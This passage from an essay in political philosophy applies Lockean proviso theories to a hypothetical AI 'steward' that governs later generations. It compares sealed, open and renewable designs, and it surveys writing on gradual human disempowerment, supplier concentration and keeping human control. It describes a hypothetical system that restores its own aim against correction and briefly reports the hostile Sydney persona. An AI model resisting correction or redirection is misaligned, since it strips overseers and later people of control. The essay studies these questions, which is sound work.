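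Otsuka's theory doesn't require that people have a say in how they are governed, provided they have a good enough option to leave. He accepts that free and equal people may set up strict or hierarchical societies. The owners of neighbouring estates as large as Paris could agree that anyone who sets foot there accepts rules about dress, drink and worship. Similarly, a town could live under a steward that nobody can change, as long as everyone who grows up there can leave for somewhere decent. This argument from the proviso therefore requires that people could live under some other arrangement, which the founders can provide by leaving room for alternatives. It doesn't give people a right to redirect the system they live under.

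### When leaving is not enough

If the steward runs the whole world, successors cannot leave, so they can consent only by having a say in how they are governed. This is the simplest case in which the option to leave fails to secure consent, but it can also fail when there is plenty of room outside the steward's control.

The successors can't get everything they want by leaving. Nine in ten of them would like slower growth and more wild country, and they want it in the country where they live. If leaving were their only option, nine million people would have to move out and start again so that one million could keep the fields, the hospitals and the steward. Locke's theory doesn't support that. He says that when people unite into a community, the majority may decide for the rest, and that a body needing everyone's agreement would hardly "outlast the day it was born in" (§98). He allows communities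 to require more than a bare majority if they expressly agree to it (§99). The successors made no such agreement, and no majority of theirs, however large, can change what the steward does.

The steward can also affect people who have left it. If it drains the hills to irrigate its wheat, it dries up the river in the valley where they now live. They then live under its decisions without using anything it makes, and they would need some say over what it does to the river.

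The option to leave can also run out. If the founders reserve some plots for people who want to live without the steward, and leavers pass those plots on to their own heirs, the reserve will fill up just as the whole island did. Locke remarks that people consent separately, as each comes of age, which is why nobody notices them doing it (§117). Because people come of age at different times, a single offer of exit at the beginning does nothing for someone who turns 21 three centuries later. The reserve would have to grow or change hands, somebody would have to keep the steward from expanding into it, and leavers would owe their own children a way out too.

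### Constitutions also bind later people

Americans still live under a constitution written more than two centuries ago, and most people don't call this tyranny. The founders of an AI steward can argue that it, too, may outlast the people who set it up.

One common reply is that later people can amend a constitution. Jefferson granted that a power of repeal might be as good as an expiry date if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. But he objected that the people can't all assemble, their representation is unequal, factions capture public councils and bribes corrupt them. It also matters whether a rule stays or lapses by default. Suppose 70 of every 100 successors want a new aim for the steward, but the rules require 75, so the old aim stays. If the aim lapsed every 19 years unless a majority renewed it, the 30 who like it would lose. Ratifying an amendment to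 the American constitution takes three-quarters of the states, so 13 of the 50 can block a change that all the others want.

But Jefferson's remedy doesn't transfer easily to machines. When a statute lapsed in 1789, farmers kept ploughing. If the steward's aim lapsed before the parties agreed on a new one, the power stations and hospitals might stop.

A constitution's amendment rule is also a poor guide to how tightly it binds people, because constitutions work only through the living. Meijers (2018), in *Justice Between Generations*, observes that a would-be dictator can disregard a rigid constitution as easily as a flexible one, and that a state can start over, as France, now on its Fifth Republic, has done several times. Judges reinterpret old words, and officials stop enforcing them. Even private instructions can be changed in this way. Lechterman describes Thomas Betton, an Englishman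 who died in 1723 and left half the income of a trust to be spent "forever" on freeing British slaves in Turkey or Barbary. That slave market disappeared in the 1830s. Judges in many places may redirect a trust whose purpose has become impossible, and some may do so when it has become merely wasteful. A machine with Betton's instructions and no way to revise them would still be setting aside money to free those slaves.

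A constitution that nobody can lawfully amend may leave later people freer than an AI system with a generous amendment clause that doesn't work. Comparing the AI steward to a constitution therefore supports the founders' case only if their successors can in fact replace it, as the French replaced the Fourth Republic.

The founders can also argue that some things ought to be hard to change. Meijers reports the argument that later people have no right to abolish basic rights, even if they disagree with them, so the framers do not wrong them by entrenching those rights. He also reports two replies. The first is that the present generation may be mistaken about what justice requires. The second is that most people would object if Zimbabwe imposed a constitution on Japan, however fair its terms, and it is hard to say why imposing one on the future is different. Gosseries, whom Meijers quotes,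 concludes that we must choose between a fair constitution that later people can change and a rigid one that is unfair because they can't.

The choice is starker for some provisions than for others. A clause that guarantees elections every five years limits each generation so that the next can also choose how it is governed. The instruction to raise living standards as far as the founders' laws allow denies that choice to every later generation. A clause that protects a minority's religion falls in between. It overrides a later majority, but without it the minority might lose both its political voice and any safe way to leave.

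## Four ways of handing on an AI system, judged by each reading

Suppose the founders have built the steward but haven't yet fixed its aim. They can hand it on in four ways. The living standards are illustrative, like the earlier ones.

- *The sealed steward* is the original case. The successors live at 300 and can't change the system.
- *The paper right* also leaves them at 300. The law lets a majority change the steward's aim, but the founders trained nobody to do it, and the steward's own work uses all the computing power that retraining would need.
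- *The open steward* leaves them at 220. They have everything they need to redirect the system, from trained engineers to farms they can run by hand. They may change it in any way at any time, and they may even lock it.
- *The renewable steward* leaves them at 260. They can redirect this system too, but each generation must hand on as much of that capacity as it received. The aim comes up for renewal every 20 years, and people can stop the system in an emergency.

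The open steward leaves the successors with 80 fewer units than the sealed one does. The founders had to pay for the engineers and the spare farms, and a system that may get new orders any week can't safely start projects that take decades to produce benefits. The renewable steward recovers half of the loss because it can plan between renewals.

### The verdicts

None of the theorists discusses these cases, so the verdicts below extend their rules. The first three columns use the earlier figures: a highest baseline of 100, a decent level of 20, and founders who lived at 100. They compare generations rather than individuals, because different people would be born under each choice.

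| Handover | No worse off | Decent share | Equal opportunity | Mack's proviso | Otsuka's consent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed steward (300) | Passes | Passes while the steward works | Passes by value, though some successors might swap places with the founders | Doubtful | Fails |
| Paper right (300) | Passes | Passes while the steward works | Same as the sealed steward | Doubtful | Fails |
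| Open steward (220) | Passes | Passes | Passes, though the successors could lock out their descendants | Depends on the majority | Depends on the majority |
| Renewable steward (260) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Depends on the majority | Depends on the majority |

The readings based on living standards hardly distinguish the four handovers, because even 220 is more than twice the highest baseline. The founders could have left successors with the open steward 80 units more, but no version of the proviso requires people to leave as much as they can. Under these readings, the founders may therefore give up 80 units of their successors' wealth to keep the steward open, or give up their successors' control to gain 80 units.

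The equal-opportunity reading comes closest to separating the arrangements, if we ask whether any successor would prefer the founders' share to her own. With the open steward, successors have 220 and as much control as the founders had with 100, so they have no reason to swap, however much they value control. With the renewable steward, successors lack only the power to lock the system. A successor would want the founders' share only if she valued the power to bind her descendants at more than 160 units. With the sealed steward, the answer depends on how much each successor values having a say.

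In *Review of “Libertarianism Without Inequality” from 2005* (2005), a reviewer reads Otsuka's rule as forbidding inequalities that come from controlling resources outside one's own mind and body. The rule does not seem to forbid the sealed steward, although it sounds as if it would. It is about how advantageous people's shares are, and here the successors, who control nothing, have three times as much as the people who had control.

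The paper right does no better than the sealed steward in any column. Mack's proviso protects abilities, and a vote that changes nothing doesn't give people a new ability. Otsuka's test is whether people could live under some other arrangement, and they can't. The vote might even mislead people, because successors who vote every few years appear to have agreed to the result.

However, the paper right has an advantage that the table doesn't show, because nobody may lawfully stop the successors from training engineers and building computers. If that took 60 units a year from their living standard for ten years, they could live at 240 in the meantime and then use their right. The sealed steward's successors have no such option, because the system restores its own aim. So the paper right is worth something if the successors can buy what is missing, but nothing if the steward won't spare the materials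 or the founders' knowledge can't be recovered.

### Why control by a majority isn't enough

The open steward doesn't clearly pass the last two tests, even though its successors control everything, because they do so by majority vote and the steward still runs every farm. If nine million successors vote to turn the valleys back into marsh, the other million can't plant wheat anywhere.

Steiner and Vallentyne set aside *joint-ownership left-libertarianism*, which holds that natural resources belong to everyone collectively, so nobody may appropriate any, or perhaps even use them, without collective consent. They doubt that owning oneself means much if each person needs other people's agreement to use anything, and they add that people who live at different times can't possibly get each other's consent. An open steward that runs all the land puts each successor in much the same position towards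 the majority.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that if an AI system's built-in norms coerce its users, the coercers are the people who decide how the system behaves, and the system is only their means. With the sealed steward those people are dead, and with the open steward they are the majority. Whether the norms coerce anyone also depends on background conditions. These plausibly include whether users have somewhere else to go, which would bring the argument close to Otsuka's.

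The same paper lists what someone must show in order to defend public control as a way of preventing illegitimate coercion:

1. An AI system's norms can coerce people.
2. That coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure would justify it.
4. Control by experts could not prevent it.

It is hard to show that the fourth holds for the steward. A panel of experts that gave each objector land and an AI system of her own would coerce fewer people than a majority that gave objectors nothing. So giving objectors a real option to leave is still the easiest way to meet Otsuka's test.

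A second weakness of the open steward is that later generations may lock it. Suppose each generation has a one-in-twenty chance of doing so. The tenth generation then inherits an open system only if none of the previous nine locked it, which has a probability of 0.95⁹, or about 63 per cent. The proviso would apply to whoever locked it just as it applies to the founders, but that wouldn't help the tenth generation.

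The renewable steward avoids this only if the duty to hand on control lasts. The founders could preserve that duty with the methods *AGI and Lock-in* describes for preserving an aim. They would also need a rule for failed renewal votes. After a failed vote, the steward could keep food, power and hospitals going but start nothing new, which would keep people safe without letting supporters of the old aim win by default.

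### Whether the wealth would last

The table assumes that the sealed steward keeps delivering 300. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this, at least where an AI system doesn't faithfully serve people. It considers the objection that growth will make people cheap to support, so they would stay at their baseline even if bargaining with AI failed. It answers that an AI system that can outbid people for land, energy and materials reduces what they keep.

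Growth doesn't settle the matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people need 10 units of energy to live. That is a tenth of the energy in an economy that uses 100 units, but only a thousandth in one that uses 10,000. But if people can pay only 5 for a unit that an AI system can turn into something worth 50, they will be outbid however little they need.

Laws could also protect people, a possibility the paper considers. Institutions can keep a weak party above its baseline by penalizing the strong one for conflict, but only while the penalty is large relative to what the AI system can produce. A penalty of 10 is a fifth of an output of 50 but only a hundredth of an output of 1,000. Laws that still bound the AI after people had lost their leverage would work, but people's protection would then depend on whoever enforced those laws.

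So a follower of Nozick, who cares only about the baseline, has some reason to care about control. Suppose a sealed steward that goes wrong leaves people at 5, the level of raw nature, while people who inherit the renewable steward could repair it and stay at 260. The sealed steward then does better on average than the renewable one only if its chance of going wrong is below 40/295, or about 14 per cent. It does better than the open steward only if that chance is below 80/295, or about 27 per cent. Someone confident in the sealed steward would still prefer it, so the argument depends on how much confidence the founders are entitled to.

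### What people are handing on now

Nobody has built a steward, but many people already depend on AI systems they can't change. How much of the capacity to redirect these systems passes to later generations depends on the same five parts as in the steward case.

For *understanding*, the most worrying claim is that once people expect AI to take over a task, firms and workers have less reason to develop the human skill. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. A hospital that expects software to read its scans in five years has little reason to begin a ten-year training programme for doctors who could check the software. The skill can therefore decline before the software is good enough to replace it. This prediction is based on incentives, not on measured loss of skill, and a hospital that worried about errors might train more doctors.

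*Reach* is easier to measure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate by Tully and colleagues (2025) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through APIs. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model that runs on someone else's computers. The customer can choose what to ask and can switch supplier, but can't access the model's internals to change them.

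Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Meta did so for Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 405 billion of them. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. But running the model takes a cluster of specialised processors, and training a replacement takes far more. Published weights are therefore valuable mainly to people who have the engineers and computing power to use them.

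As for *authority*, the people who decide how commercial systems behave mostly work for the companies that build them, within the law. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes leading AI research as controlled by seven large American technology companies and a handful of others, with support from banks, research organisations and government agencies, and notes that in China the state is putting vast resources into it. Voters can influence these companies through legislation, which is more than the steward's successors can do, but a later generation will inherit that influence only if its laws still bind whoever runs the systems.

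An episode from early 2023 bears on *compliance*. Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes presented itself as a character called Sydney, which was volatile, defensive and occasionally hostile. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, models from other companies, including Llama 3.1 405B, behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting, and commercial developers now usually adjust the versions they sell to prevent it. They consider the harm small. But a trait that nobody chose passed from one company's system to others through published text, and developers who correct the version they sell may leave the trait in the underlying model.

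An *alternative* is harder to keep when everyone depends on the same few suppliers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* warns that failures at the three big providers could spread to many companies at once. Suppose 100 firms each use a different supplier, and each supplier fails one day in a hundred. On an average day, one firm is in trouble and the other 99 can help. If all 100 use the same supplier, nothing goes wrong on most days, but when that supplier fails, all the firms are in trouble and none can help the others.

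### Losing influence without a seizure

The founders of the steward make a single decision on one day, but *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a loss of influence that nobody decides on. Kulveit and his co-authors expect the economy to stop needing people's work, and they make a similar argument about states and culture.

States have depended on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers has pushed governments to build schools and extend political rights, and Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as places where this helped turn autocracies into democracies. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders. Where this dependence is weak, as in states that live off oil revenue, governments are freer to ignore their citizens. A state whose taxes come from AI companies and whose police are machines would have the same freedom.

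Culture has had a similar limit. An ideology that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, but one that AI systems could spread by themselves wouldn't depend on human followers to survive.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that using one of the three systems to correct another can move the problem instead of solving it. If AI takes people's jobs and the state replaces their wages with a monthly payment, they can still buy food, but they now depend on the state, which no longer needs their taxes.

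This drift would end in something like the paper right, with ministers relying on AI systems to tell them what laws to pass and even what the existing law says. The proviso is hard to apply here because there is no obvious appropriator. Even if people can break Mack's proviso jointly, the generation that inherits the result of a drift can't identify a group that holds what it lost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that control isn't always zero-sum, and several groups can lose it at once.

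### Whether the drift is likely

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in charge. It estimates that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite technically aligned AI are perhaps a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

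The notes' main economic point is that people will still own the capital. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to owners, who are human. If they do earn wages, people can tax them. For example, if AI systems earned 200 of an economy's total income of 300 and the state took half of their earnings, people would have their own 100 plus 100 in tax, or two-thirds of the total. The notes also argue that people with money would still decide which culture sells, and that the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would have every reason to avoid losing power themselves, and truthful AI advisers to help them.

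The tax depends on a state that still answers to its citizens, and Kulveit and his co-authors expect that accountability to weaken. The notes largely accept this, and grant that most people could lose influence through market pressure, without a coup, while owners and officials keep theirs.

Concentrated control is the easier case for the proviso. If living people hold the controls, newcomers can demand their share on the equal-opportunity reading, as the 20 newcomers did from the ten people holding 90 units. If the holders pass the controls to their children, a left-libertarian might follow Steiner and Vallentyne, who expect any restriction on gifts to be a tax on gifts that upset equal starting points, usually below 100 per cent and at the rate that most benefits those with least. But the tax would redistribute money and leave the children with the controls.

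People are selfish and often incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. That is a good argument for having a steward, but not for choosing the sealed one over the renewable one. The renewable steward also makes nearly all the daily decisions, and the successors who inherit it give up only 40 units for the power to take those decisions back.

A further criticism is that gradual problems can wait, because people will understand them better as they appear and will have AI to help. In a comment under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even if everyone had a faithful AI representative, the representatives might not solve collective problems in people's favour. If neighbouring towns in an arms race each had an AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a truce, or they might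 race to commit themselves to threats first. The commenter isn't certain, and says the crux is whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

Waiting is also riskier for control than for wealth, because people who have lost control may lack the means to ask for it back by the time they notice, while people who are getting poorer can still ask for money later.

Jedlička raises the opposite objection, that people won't stay passive. He thinks *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios treat technology as the driving force and include only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening and act on it, sometimes drastically. In his example, customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Similarly, people who expect powerful AI could respond with strikes, bans or political conflict long before it arrives,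 and trends could reverse.

He has plenty of historical support. But resistance works best while the economy and the army still need people, so his argument is partly a reason to settle what later people will inherit before that changes.

### A right to use AI

*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (December 2025) proposes a right to use AI, but not to change it. Jon Crowcroft and three colleagues fear that scarce energy and crowded networks will lead companies to ration AI. They estimate that if 1.47 billion phone users each sent 60 requests a second at peak times, the total would reach 88 billion requests a second. They note that neither the EU's AI Act nor American law guarantees access.

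One of several proposed rules for sharing AI fairly is max-min fairness, which raises the smallest shares first. Suppose a system can answer 90 requests and three people want 10, 40 and 60. The first gets 10, and the other two get 40 each.

The sealed steward could apply that rule for centuries without giving anyone a say in how it answers.

The proposal's technical design could give later people more control than the right it proposes. Crowcroft and his colleagues want to split AI into smaller components that run on phones, in neighbourhoods and in regional data centres, which they say would distribute control and remove single points of failure. If local operators could alter their components, or keep them running when the centre failed, later people would inherit some of the capacity to redirect the system. The right doesn't require that, and a company could run thousands of local components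 that only it can change.

### What a builder could do, and what it would cost

Builders who wanted to hand on something like the renewable steward would have to give up 40 units. These might divide as follows, though the figures are again illustrative.

| Step | What it protects | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|
| Give living people the keys, and keep earlier versions and machines that can run them | Reach | 3 |
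| Train engineers and practise redirecting the system | Understanding and compliance | 12 |
| Keep some farms and power stations that people can run by hand | Alternative | 15 |
| Renew the aim every 20 years | Authority | 10 |

Keeping earlier versions is cheap because the weights of a large model fit on a hard drive, but the machines that run them wear out and somebody has to replace them. The keys also cost little, but they add risk. If nine people hold keys and any one of them can change the system, a thief needs to corrupt only one. If all nine must agree, a single death or refusal can lock it. Requiring five of the nine avoids both problems but slows action in an emergency.

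Practice matters because nobody can tell whether a system will accept a correction until someone makes one. Every few years, the engineers could change a minor part of the system's aim, such as which fields lie fallow, and check a month later whether the change has lasted. These drills would also show whether the engineers still know how to correct the system, though some will go wrong and ruin a harvest.

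The spare farms are the most expensive step. If people run 10 of the island's 100 plots by hand and get half the usual yield, the harvest falls by 5 per cent. If the rest of the economy falls in proportion, the living standard drops from 300 to 285. Builders might reasonably resent losing this much every year for farms they hope never to need. The plots could also serve people who want to live without the steward, which would partly meet Mack's and Otsuka's conditions.

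A renewal vote has a drawback besides delay. Voters who learn about the world mainly through the steward may vote for whatever it has led them to expect. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would necessarily serve people better in the long run, because it leaves the state more exposed to changes in culture. They suggest more representative procedures, AI delegates that argue for people's interests, and rules that keep AI output understandable to humans. They also suggest measuring how much influence people still have, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money the systems spend unsupervised. Builders could publish these figures before each vote with little effort.

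The table leaves out competition between countries. Suppose a careful country and a careless rival start with economies of the same size, and the careful one grows by 2.5 per cent a year while the rival grows by 3 per cent. After 50 years the rival's economy will be about 28 per cent larger. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that the more value a safeguard sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

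Governments could coordinate by controlling chips and data centres, which *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* describes as a way to keep leverage over AI. That would protect careful builders from being undercut, but it would also give whoever controlled the chips power over everybody else's systems. The next generation would need some way to take that power back too.
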